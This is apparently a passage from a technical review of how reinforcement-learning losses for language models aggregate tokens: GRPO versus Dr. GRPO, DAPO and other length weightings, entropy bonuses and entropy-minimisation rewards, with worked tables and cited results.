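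The study does not report how many tokens the actions contain, so length could explain some or all of the gap. If both kinds of action average 40 tokens, the means are 0.305 and 0.256 nats per token. But if both average 0.25 nats per token, the actions have about 49 and 41 tokens, and the whole gap comes from length. Dividing each model's total surprisal by its total number of action tokens would show whether a gap remains per token. The trained model's figure would still not be its entropy, because the base model supplied the probabilities.

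Zhu and colleagues contrast these similar figures with a large gap over whole trajectories. For each turn, they subtract the response's log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under the trained model, then add up the differences. The total is about 228 for successful trajectories from the trained model and 26 for those from the base model. They suggest that individually plausible actions combine into trajectories the base model would rarely produce. However, the trajectory totals include reasoning tokens, unlike the action figures, so changes in the reasoning may explain some of the contrast.

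Length seems to explain little of the trajectory gap. Zhu and colleagues matched 193 pairs of trajectories across 89 tasks, with both trajectories in a pair coming from the same task and differing in token count by at most 10%. The difference between the models was still 185.9 nats, compared with about 202 in the main analysis, although the two figures may not cover the same trajectories. On BFCL, a tool-use test, the difference was 805.8 nats for 283 matched pairs. Both matched figures are in nats per trajectory, so the larger one does not necessarily mean a larger change per token.

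## Why Dr. GRPO removes length normalisation from the loss

The choice between adding and averaging over tokens also arises in the training loss, where it changes what the model learns. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this average biases training, and propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes it. Their argument starts from the fact that the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, which also underlies the chain rule for entropy. The argument doesn't show that token entropies should be added too.

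### Where GRPO divides by length

For a group of G responses to one prompt, GRPO maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min( rᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and rᵢₜ is the probability ratio that the clipping rule limits. Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so training weights the gradient of each token's log-probability by Aᵢ/Tᵢ, apart from the common factor 1/G.

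Dr. GRPO replaces 1/Tᵢ with 1/M, where M is a constant such as the maximum response length. The choice of M only rescales the gradient. Dr. GRPO also defines the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

Consider two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, both with an advantage of −0.5:

| | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
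| Weight per token, divided by own length (GRPO) | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Weight per token, divided by a constant 1,000 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| Total weight, divided by own length (GRPO) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total weight, divided by a constant 1,000 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

GRPO penalises each token of the short wrong answer ten times as heavily as each token of the long one. Making a wrong answer longer therefore reduces its penalty per token. For right answers, GRPO reinforces each token of a short answer more strongly than each token of a long one.

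### The derivation

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is π(y)R(y) summed over all possible responses y. The gradient of a probability is the probability multiplied by the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇E[R] = E[R × ∇ln π(y)]

The log-probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is a sum as well:

∇E[R] = E[R × (∇ln π(y₁) + ∇ln π(y₂ | y₁) + … )]

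Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change this expectation. Probabilities add up to one whatever the network's weights are, so the average of ∇ln π(y) is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by the baseline. GRPO's baseline is the group mean, which includes the response's own reward. This multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight responses, and a higher learning rate can make up for it.

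The derivation never divides by the response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards, so Liu and colleagues conclude that neither belongs in the objective. "Unbiased" here means that the average update has the direction of the gradient of expected reward. The derivation covers fresh rollouts before clipping takes effect, so it doesn't guarantee that every step of a real run is unbiased.

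A token the policy was certain to write has a gradient of zero, so its weight in the loss has no effect. This is why the constant need not favour length, even though it gives the long answer in the table ten times the total weight of the short one. Suppose an answer contains ten real choices and 90 certain tokens, and a longer version has the same ten choices and 990 certain tokens. With the constant, the summed gradient is the same for both. Dividing by length makes the gradient from each choice ten times smaller in the longer version, just as routine text dilutes mean entropy.

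Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, works out what the divided update follows instead. For a fixed baseline b,

E[(1/T)(R − b)∇ln π(y)] = ∇E[R/T] − b∇E[1/T]

The update thus treats each response as if it were worth (R − b)/T. With b = 0.5, the values are:

| Response | Value without division | Value divided by length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.5 | +0.005 |
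| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.5 | −0.005 |

The update still ranks right answers above wrong ones, but it now also favours some lengths over others. The baseline now biases the update too, because it sets how strongly the update favours long wrong answers over short ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation, by contrast, gives some questions more weight than others. When one of eight answers is right, the standard deviation is 0.331, and when four are right, it is 0.5. GRPO therefore gives the harder question about 1.5 times the weight.

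### The experiment and the code audit

Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on questions from the MATH dataset with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in response length.

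These results fit the derivation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length normalisation, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisors at once. The paper's figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO, fit less well with a bias that mainly lengthens wrong answers. During training, the average length of wrong answers rose from 1,039 to 8,206 characters and that of right answers from 621 to 4,965. Wrong answers were therefore 1.67 times as long as right ones before training and 1.65 times as long after it. However, the averages leave out truncated responses, and the mix of questions behind each average changed during training. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard questions produce both longer answers and more errors, which would explain a gap without any bias in the loss.

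Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source implementations of PPO: trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's objective sums over tokens. This mismatch predates GRPO's publication. They suspect that it comes from pretraining, where software packs text into fixed-length contexts, so taking the mean divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so taking the mean introduces a bias. Knowing which algorithm a run used is therefore not enough to know which loss it used.

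### Whether the bias makes answers longer

GRPO's division by response length favours short right answers and long wrong ones, so its effect on average length isn't obvious. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a single response in isolation and derives that a positive advantage raises the probability of stopping earlier. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a fine-tuning method trained on right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than a version trained only on right ones. Wrong answers therefore seem to contribute to the growth in length, although learning from them could lengthen outputs for reasons unrelated to the division.

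*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the two preferences roughly cancel within a group in GRPO, because right and wrong responses make balanced contributions to the gradient. It finds the bias more important in GSPO, a related method that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO encourages longer responses only when the right responses in a group are longer than the wrong ones. On this account, GRPO amplifies any existing relation between length and correctness in the samples.

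Both accounts could be true alongside that of Liu and colleagues if wrong answers look different from right ones. Suppose right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, so there is no overall pressure on length. If wrong answers tend to contain recognisable signs of error, such as two results that contradict each other, the model can still learn to write more after those signs and less elsewhere. Wrong answers would then get longer while the average length barely changed. Tracking the lengths of right and wrong answers separately is therefore a better test for the bias than tracking the overall average.

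In some tasks, dividing the loss by response length shortens responses. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list the objects in crowded images. A successful rollout with about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, whereas one that stops early may be a tenth as long. At equal advantage, GRPO gives each token of the short rollout ten times the weight. Early in training, short rollouts were also more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects. The paper therefore divides by a constant instead, as Dr. GRPO does.

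*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that unequal weights also bias the gradients on opening tokens that several responses share. For example, a right answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 1,000 might begin with the same sentence and have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. With equal weights per token, their contributions to the gradient on that sentence cancel, which is reasonable because the sentence led to one success and one failure. Under GRPO, each shared token gets a net weight of 0.5/100 − 0.5/1,000 = +0.0045, so the model learns to favour the opening only because the right answer was shorter.

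### DAPO and other weightings

Yu and colleagues released DAPO, an open-source system for training language models, in 2025. Its loss adds the terms for all tokens and divides by the total number of tokens:

J = (1/ΣTᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ min( rᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(…) Aᵢ )

DAPO applies the pooled token mean to the loss and also changes the clipping limits. As Verma points out, its average differs from GRPO's by a single line of code, and most people don't know they are choosing between the two.

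*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. It splits the group into responses with positive and negative advantages, takes the mean over all tokens in each part, and weights the two means by the number of responses in each part. The table compares the rules for a group with two right answers, of 100 and 300 tokens, and two wrong answers, of 400 and 1,200 tokens. Right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and wrong answers −0.5. The weights per token are in thousandths.

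| Rule | Right, 100 | Right, 300 | Wrong, 400 | Wrong, 1,200 | Total weight, right and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 1.25 | 0.42 | −0.31 | −0.10 | +0.25, −0.25 |
| DAPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.10, −0.40 |
| Dr. GRPO, constant 500 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.10, −0.40 |
| Balanced Aggregation | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.16 | −0.16 | +0.25, −0.25 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO have identical rows because Dr. GRPO's constant equals this group's average length. In a group averaging 1,000 tokens, DAPO would halve the weight of every token, while Dr. GRPO would leave it unchanged.

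This resemblance probably explains why some later papers describe Dr. GRPO as normalising by length. Huang and colleagues state that Dr. GRPO averages over all tokens in the group, as DAPO does. In *λ-GRPO*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe it as applying a scaling based on average length. Their formula is correct, but their description wrongly suggests a dependence on length. The average length in the formula cancels against the total length in the denominator, leaving 1/G. They also omit Dr. GRPO from their experiments, reasoning that it differs from DAPO only by a factor that is constant within each group.

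That factor matters because all prompts share one network. Suppose one prompt always gets responses of 100 tokens and another always gets 1,000. A small change to the network would raise the success rate by one percentage point on the first prompt and lower it by two points on the second. The change lowers average success, so an unbiased update would not make it. Dividing each prompt's gradient by its response length makes the weighted sum positive (1/100 − 2/1,000 = +0.008), so the update makes the change. GRPO has this problem, and so does DAPO's loss if the software pools tokens separately for each prompt. Pooling over the whole batch avoids the problem in this example, although the divisor still depends on the sampled response lengths.

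**λ-GRPO learns the weights instead of fixing them.** It measures how many standard deviations each response's length is from the group average, then converts this into a weight using a trainable number λ. With λ = 0, the rule is the same as DAPO's. A positive λ gives more weight to long responses, and a negative λ gives more weight to short ones. The adjustment is mild at the settings Wang and colleagues used. With λ = 1, a token in the 1,200-token answer above would have 1.34 times the weight of a token in the 100-token answer.

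Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 1.9, 1.0 and 1.7 points higher than under GRPO for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. GRPO and DAPO differed by at most 0.6 points, with responses limited to 2,048 tokens. However, λ is trained to increase the same objective as the network, so it shifts weight towards the response lengths associated with positive advantages. This may help in practice, but it doesn't bring the update closer to the gradient of expected reward.

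Balanced Aggregation addresses what Huang and colleagues call sign-length coupling. In the table, DAPO gives the wrong answers four times the total weight of the right ones because they contain four times as many tokens. Balanced Aggregation corrects this imbalance without making a 400-token and a 1,200-token answer count equally. Huang and colleagues tested it on two models and two training sets, measuring peak and final accuracy. It did best in 10 of the 16 comparisons in their main results.

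They explain the mixed performance of the older rules by differences in response length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had more varied response lengths, which should favour DAPO's mean, while Qwen3-1.7B had a larger length gap between right and wrong answers, which should favour GRPO's. The 7B model's peak results fit this explanation, but on one of the two training sets its final accuracy was higher with GRPO's mean (34.5%) than with DAPO's (33.6%). Length statistics alone don't seem to predict which rule will do better.

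### Long agent trajectories

When training agents, pooling can let a few very long trajectories dominate each update, because one trajectory can be many times longer than another. *EviRover* (Fan, Feng et al., 2026) trained an agent to answer questions about images using tools such as cropping and web search. It built on a method that used the pooled mean, but switched to GRPO's average per response to avoid this problem.

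They measure this with an effective sample size. If N trajectories have token counts with a coefficient of variation CV (the standard deviation divided by the mean), pooling leaves an effective number of

N / (1 + CV²)

For the four responses in the table, CV² is 0.7 and the effective number is 2.35. The longest response has 60% of all the tokens.

Fan and colleagues also show that pooling unbalances the advantages. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, but after weighting by length, the positive and negative totals differ by N times the covariance between length and advantage. If an agent searches repeatedly when it is lost, failed trajectories will tend to be long and the negative total will outweigh the positive one. Fan and colleagues see no general reason to give a trajectory a larger update merely because it has more tokens.

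This imbalance isn't necessarily a bias. Fan and colleagues write each trajectory's contribution as its length multiplied by its average token gradient. That product is the sum of the token gradients, which is what differentiating expected reward gives. Dr. GRPO also sums token gradients, so it has the same imbalance. If the extra tokens in a longer trajectory are nearly certain, the average gradient shrinks as the length grows, and the trajectory's total influence hardly changes. Fan and colleagues have a stronger argument about noise, since a few long trajectories with large, erratic gradients can make an update unreliable even if it is right on average.

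He, Luo and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *ΔL Normalization*. They sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B and found that the variance of a response's gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. They then compared the aggregation rules on CountDown, an arithmetic task, keeping everything else the same. The figures are average accuracy over eight samples per problem.

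| Rule | 3B model, limit 3,072 tokens | 3B model, limit 8,192 tokens | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO's mean per response | 81.1% | 87.4% | 82.7% |
| DAPO's pooled mean | 80.0% | 84.1% | 80.4% |
| Dr. GRPO's constant | 78.1% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ΔL Normalization | 84.7% | 89.8% | 82.1% |

Dr. GRPO's constant did worst in all three settings, so a biased but less noisy update can train a model better than an unbiased one, at least on this task.

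The method of He and colleagues weights each response by one over its length, then rescales the weights in the group so that they add up to a constant. They describe the result as unbiased. But for a single prompt these weights are GRPO's weights multiplied by a common factor, so if both methods use the same advantages, the update has exactly the direction of GRPO's. Their proof assumes that responses of every length give the right gradient on average. The derivation guarantees this only for the average over all lengths together, because the policy's choices also determine how long a response is. (They mention a milder setting of the weights, which they used for mathematics, and the same objection applies to it.)

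### The impossibility theorem

*On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) proves that no length-based weighting can be both unbiased and length-invariant when the reward depends only on the outcome. Schwab notes that the theorem rests on explicit realisability assumptions about what the policy can represent.

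The two-prompt example illustrates why the aims conflict. An unbiased rule must weight the 100-token and 1,000-token prompts equally, or it may accept a change that lowers average success. Since this applies to any pair of lengths, the weight per token must be constant. But then a response with ten times as many tokens has ten times the total weight. Giving every response the same total weight requires dividing by length, as GRPO does, which brings back the bias. Dr. GRPO omits this division to keep the gradient unbiased.

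A biased update can still improve the policy if its direction is roughly right, but Schwab gives an exact example in which dividing by length makes the policy worse. The policy fails in 100 steps with probability 0.1, succeeds in one step with probability 0.1 and succeeds in 100 steps with probability 0.8. Dividing by length gives the one-step success 100 times the weight of the other outcomes. The update raises the probability of the one-step success but lowers that of the 100-step success by more, so failure also becomes more likely.

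This reversal requires large differences in length. For these starting probabilities, the long outcomes must be more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab checked 1,176 starting policies with the same three outcomes and found no reversals when the length ratio was 10 or less, and reversals in 13% of them when it was 100. The lengths must also vary among the successes or among the failures. It isn't enough for failures to be longer than successes on average.

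An update that starts in the wrong direction can still do well eventually. In a small simulated task with several branches, Schwab averaged 32 runs of each method. After 512 trajectories, expected reward had fallen by 0.0036 with division by length and risen by 0.0213 without it. After 8,192 trajectories, expected reward was higher with division, at 0.971 against 0.955. The same reversal occurred at half and double the learning rate. The theorem describes what an update can guarantee, so it doesn't predict which method will produce the better model.

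Two lines of work avoid parts of the conflict by changing something other than the weights. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning* that responses of different lengths are not properly comparable, and they construct training pairs whose responses have equal length. Every rule in this section then gives both responses in a pair the same weight per token, apart from their advantages. The rules can still differ in how they weight one pair relative to another, and selecting responses by length may change which behaviour the training data represents.

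*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a different loss, which squares an error for each response. If a policy brings every error to zero, it minimises this loss under any positive weights, including 1/length. The weights matter when the model can't bring every error to zero at once. Weighting by 1/length then makes a 100-token response count ten times as much as a 1,000-token response with the same error.

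### What carries over to entropy

The argument for Dr. GRPO depends on training having a target, the gradient of expected reward, which determines the weight of each token up to a constant. Comparing the entropies of two trajectories has no such target until someone decides what the comparison is for. By the chain rule, adding token entropies gives the entropy of the trajectory distribution, whichever loss trained the policy. This doesn't establish that the sum is the right measure for comparing the uncertainty of a short trajectory with that of a long one.

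Gradients and entropies also behave differently when summed. Token gradients can point in opposite directions, and they average to zero over the tokens the policy might have drawn. Extra routine tokens that don't affect the reward therefore add noise to Dr. GRPO's update but don't shift it on average. Token entropies are never negative, so they can't cancel. Summing over tokens therefore makes a measure of uncertainty depend strongly on length, even though it removes a length bias from the loss. In the earlier decision-token example, extra routine text roughly doubled the summed entropy without making any decision less certain.

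Training with Dr. GRPO is therefore consistent with logging an average entropy per token. The loss can still affect the logged entropy by changing response lengths, so a comparison of entropy between GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs should include the lengths of right and wrong answers. The loss may also affect entropy more directly. Fan and colleagues point out that pushing down a token that already has a high probability tends to flatten the distribution at that position, so a rule that gives long failures more weight could raise the entropy of the decisions themselves.

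## Entropy bonuses, entropy rewards and logged entropy

Training can optimise entropy as well as log it, either by adding an entropy bonus with coefficient β or by using low entropy as the reward. The aggregation rule then affects both what the model learns and the logged value.

### How strong a coefficient is

For a response of length L,

β × sum = βL × mean

A summed term with coefficient β therefore acts on a response like a mean term with coefficient βL. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) states this as a lemma for a KL penalty, which keeps a small model close to a larger teacher. The proof uses only the definitions of a sum and a mean, so it holds for entropy too. With β = 0.001 and 0.25 nats per token, the terms are:

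| | 200 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summed term | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Mean term | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Coefficient a mean term would need to match the sum | 0.2 | 4 |

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the summed entropy term for the long response is worth as much as a correct answer, while the mean term is negligible. A coefficient copied from a paper that aggregates entropy differently can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

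*Distill Where the Student Goes* uses the mean KL per token so that the penalty's strength doesn't depend on length. But the mean controls total drift less tightly. A mean KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens and 40 nats over 4,000.

The lemma describes the total for a response, which matters when entropy is part of the reward. A bonus is usually a separate term in the loss, where its weight at each token matters more. GRPO weights each token by A/L, where A is the advantage, and a bonus averaged over the same response has a weight of β/L. The ratio of the bonus weight to the policy-loss weight is therefore β/A at any length. The ratio is the same if both terms are summed, so a summed bonus does not become too strong for long responses if the policy loss is also summed.

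When the policy loss and the entropy bonus are normalized differently, their relative weight at each token depends on response length. Suppose the policy loss is divided by a constant, as in Dr. GRPO, while the bonus is averaged over the tokens in each response. Relative to the reward term, the bonus is then 20 times as strong at a token in a 200-token response as at one in a 4,000-token response.

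A run can also have an entropy bonus that its settings don't list. At each position, the KL penalty in *Distill Where the Student Goes* splits into two parts:

−KL(policy, teacher) = E[ln teacher probability] + policy entropy

Penalising KL therefore rewards entropy with the same coefficient, but it also pulls the policy towards tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. If the teacher has lower entropy than the policy, the second effect can outweigh the first and reduce the policy's entropy.

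### Which way a bonus pushes length

An entropy bonus in the loss normally includes only the part of the entropy gradient that comes from changes in the token distributions. It omits the part that comes from changes in the contexts reached. That part would make responses with high total entropy more probable, as if their entropy were a reward. *Distill Where the Student Goes* omits the corresponding part of the gradient for its KL penalty, and describes this as standard practice because that part is noisy.

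The omission can reverse the effect on length. Take the model that can only write "very" or stop:

| Probability of stopping | Average number of choices | Entropy per choice (nats) | Expected sum (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.199 | 3.97 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.325 | 3.25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.500 | 2.50 |

If the probability of stopping starts at 0.1, the full gradient of the summed entropy lowers it, because longer responses have more total entropy. The usual bonus raises it towards 0.5, where each choice is most uncertain, so responses get shorter. A mean bonus also shortens them, with or without the second part of the gradient, because every position has the same entropy.

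In ordinary text, an extra token can add entropy but never subtract it, so the full gradient of a summed bonus favours longer responses. An extra token raises a mean bonus only if its entropy is above the response's current mean. When training minimises entropy instead, a sum favours stopping early and a mean favours adding predictable text.

The usual entropy bonus raises the logit of any token whose surprisal exceeds the entropy at that position and lowers the logits of tokens whose surprisal is below it. It therefore makes stopping more likely where the end marker was improbable and less likely where the end marker was almost certain. Dividing the bonus by length changes the size of these effects but not their direction.

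### Why plain bonuses often fail in language models

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, attribute the failure of entropy bonuses to the size of the vocabulary. An Atari game has about ten actions, and the agent can usually recover from a random one. A language model has about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which are wrong in any given context.

An entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over these wrong tokens more than exploring a good alternative. Suppose the model is certain of one token and moves 1% of its probability elsewhere. Entropy rises to 0.056 nats if that 1% goes to a single plausible alternative, but to 0.175 nats, about three times as much, if it is spread evenly over 150,000 tokens.

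The risk from a small probability of invalid tokens grows with response length. If each token is invalid with probability ε, and one invalid token ruins the reasoning, a response of T tokens avoids this with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.001, that probability is 60% for 512 tokens and 0.03% for 8,192.

Huang and colleagues tested the role of response length by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different length limits. They used entropy bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 on MATH and on the arithmetic task Countdown. The two smaller coefficients improved accuracy at the shortest limits, 512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown. Every coefficient reduced accuracy on MATH at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. The largest coefficient lowered accuracy on Countdown by 30.0 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 at 512, almost all of the 64.12% that plain PPO reached at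 that limit.

The growing harm probably doesn't come from a summed bonus becoming stronger with length, because the runs used verl with its pooled token mean for the loss, which verl also applies to the bonus. The survival formula doesn't fully explain the results either. Top-p sampling at 0.7 would have removed most leaked tokens at test time, so the damage must have come mainly through training, where the sampler did not truncate.

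At the coefficient they chose for the main comparison, 0.001, the plain bonus had little effect in either direction:

| Task and model | PPO | PPO with plain bonus | PPO with TRE-P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, 1.5B | 57.04% | 56.64% | 58.28% |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 64.12% | 63.20% | 66.96% |
| MATH, 7B | 73.52% | 73.66% | 74.27% |
| Countdown, 7B | 72.38% | 72.60% | 75.30% |

The plain bonus also slightly lowered both models' reward on a third task, which a learned reward model scored. I read these results as evidence that a mild bonus has little value, and the length experiment as evidence that a strong one is dangerous.

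Their alternative, TRE-P, truncates the distribution at each position as top-p sampling would with a threshold of 0.99, and rewards the entropy of the result. If one token has at least 99% of the probability, the bonus is zero. A second version, TRE-K, always uses the top two tokens.

Both versions multiply the restricted entropy by ln(vocabulary size) / ln(set size). For a set of two tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the factor is 17, so a coefficient of 0.001 acts on the restricted entropy like 0.017. The same coefficient therefore gives TRE and the plain bonus different strengths. But extra strength alone probably doesn't explain TRE's advantage, since stronger plain bonuses did badly.

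The best evidence for the explanation based on unlikely tokens is that accuracy fell when the set of tokens was widened. On Countdown with the smaller model, raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered accuracy from 66.96% to 65.7%, and going from two tokens to ten lowered it from 66.28% to 65.04%. Forcing uncertainty between exactly two tokens is also a problem, because the average probability of the most likely token dropped to about 0.67 during TRE-K training on Countdown, compared with about 0.99 under plain PPO.

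*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* raises a related objection, that uniform bonuses increase entropy at the many tokens that should be predictable. A model gains nothing from being less sure how to finish a word. TRE-P partly addresses this by switching off at near-certain tokens, but elsewhere it still doesn't distinguish a choice of method from a choice of wording.

### Low entropy as the reward

Some researchers do the opposite and train models to be more certain. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, argue that a capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident, so reinforcing its confident outputs could improve accuracy without labelled answers. They compared two rewards:

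trajectory-level reward = ln π(y)

token-level reward = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ)

These rewards are the negatives of the two estimators of trajectory entropy, summed surprisal and summed token entropy, so they have the same average. But they train the model differently because the optimiser treats each reward as a fixed score.

Consider the search agent that searches half the time and then picks among four queries with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1:

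| Outcome | Trajectory-level reward | Token-level reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers at once | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Searches with its favourite query | −1.05 | −1.63 |
| Searches with another query | −3.00 | −1.63 |

The trajectory-level reward favours the usual query over the others. The token-level reward is the same for every query, so it only discourages searching. It steers the agent away from uncertain situations but doesn't directly make it more decisive in them. Its gradient includes only the part that changes which responses are probable. Agarwal and colleagues' third method supplies the other part by differentiating the token entropies directly. On fresh rollouts, the trajectory-level update equals, on average, the sum of these two parts.

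The seven-billion-parameter models were trained on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts. The reinforcement-learning methods used four rollouts per prompt. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| GRPO with checked answers | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| Direct minimisation of token entropy | 40.2% | 22.8% |
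| Token-level reward | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| Trajectory-level reward | 41.6% | 26.4% |

The entropy rewards' success in matching GRPO without labels depended on the model and the task. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training with checked answers raised MATH-500 accuracy from 40.6% to 52.0%, while the two entropy rewards raised it to only 41.0% and 41.6%. On a test of predicting individuals' values, a Qwen model started at 65.9% accuracy, and none of the three methods changed that by more than 0.4 points. Agarwal and colleagues also used a validation set to stop the reinforcement-learning runs early, which matters because later studies found that the gains don't last.

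### One name for two rewards

Both of Agarwal and colleagues' rewards are sums, but later papers often divide them by response length and keep the names. *No Free Lunch* states that it revised the trajectory-level reward in this way. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, credit Agarwal and colleagues with a formula that divides by length. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) divides by length in its table of formulas but describes the total log-probability in its text.

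Dividing entropy by length can change which responses the reward favours, so results for one version may not apply to the other. In the earlier batch of two trajectories, a reward for low total entropy favours the short one (50 nats against 90), while a reward for low mean entropy favours the long one (0.1 nats per token against 0.5).

Predictable text lowers the mean entropy per token, so a reward for low mean entropy also encourages padding. If a response has 100 tokens at 1 nat each, adding 7,900 tokens with zero entropy cuts the mean from 1 to 0.0125 nats and leaves the sum at 100 nats.

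Jin and colleagues found collapses in both directions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 6,753 programming problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens and four rewards for certainty, each divided by length. In their main results, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Mean surprisal, which they call trajectory entropy, fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21. GRPO with real test results kept mean surprisal at 0.92 and responses at about 5,300 tokens.

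Training ended differently in their experiments on training settings. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the token-level reward led to responses of about 8,100 tokens by step 160, with trajectory entropy near zero. The trajectory-level reward led to about 8,000 tokens at 0.006 nats per token. Runs with 8 or 12 rollouts collapsed to short responses. The main results also used 16 rollouts by default, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the responses first shrank and later grew.

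Jin and colleagues attribute the short collapse to shorter responses getting higher certainty scores. The formula doesn't score responses higher just for being short, so this must depend on which responses happened to have low mean entropy. Padding could explain the long collapse, but summing over tokens instead of averaging would not necessarily have prevented it. The 8,000-token outputs had a total surprisal of about 48 nats, while a run with a KL penalty ended with 1,170-token responses at 0.145 nats per token, or about 170 nats in total. A summed reward would therefore also have favoured the 8,000-token outputs.

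Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, peaked early in these runs. With the token-level reward, accuracy reached 16.6% at step 30 and ended at 13.9%, while with GRPO it reached 15.4% at step 100. The worst token-level run, which made three optimisation passes over each batch instead of one, ended at 8.3% with responses of about 8,174 tokens. Average per-token entropy would fall towards zero in a similar way for a model that writes almost nothing and for one that writes until it hits the length limit.

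*No Free Lunch* found the same early peak on mathematics. Most base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, though Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, the early gain came almost entirely from formatting:

| Training step | Right answers | Right answers in the right format | Responses in the wrong format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 291 | 260 | 67 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 | 3 |
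| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

At step 20 the model gave no more right answers than before training, and only presented them in a form the scorer accepted. The paper reports 235 right answers at step 40, but its detailed counts add up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so it seems to have swapped the two totals.

The paper also blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, then trained the blends with another certainty reward. Models with starting entropies from 0.489 to 0.828 improved, while those at 0.436 and 0.377 barely did. The paper concludes that high starting entropy makes such training useful. But the lower-entropy blends contained more of the instruction-tuned model, which presumably already formatted its answers well, so formatting could also explain the pattern.

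### What the logged number means

Training software also has to choose an aggregation rule for its logs, and it may not be the rule the user expects. In verl's 2025 code, one routine aggregates the policy loss, the entropy bonus and the logged entropy, and all three follow the setting for the loss. For the earlier batch of two trajectories, with 100 tokens at 0.5 nats and 900 at 0.1, the log would show:

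| verl loss setting | Rule | Logged entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| token-mean | Pooled token mean | 0.14 |
| seq-mean-token-mean | Per-trajectory mean | 0.30 |
| seq-mean-token-sum | Summed entropy, averaged over trajectories | 70 |

Switching the loss from the first setting to the third multiplies the logged entropy by 500, the average length, with no change to the model. Using the same rule for the entropy and the policy loss makes sense for the bonus, because the ratio of the bonus to the policy loss at each token then doesn't depend on length. But it is inconvenient for logging, because runs with different losses also log different measures of entropy.

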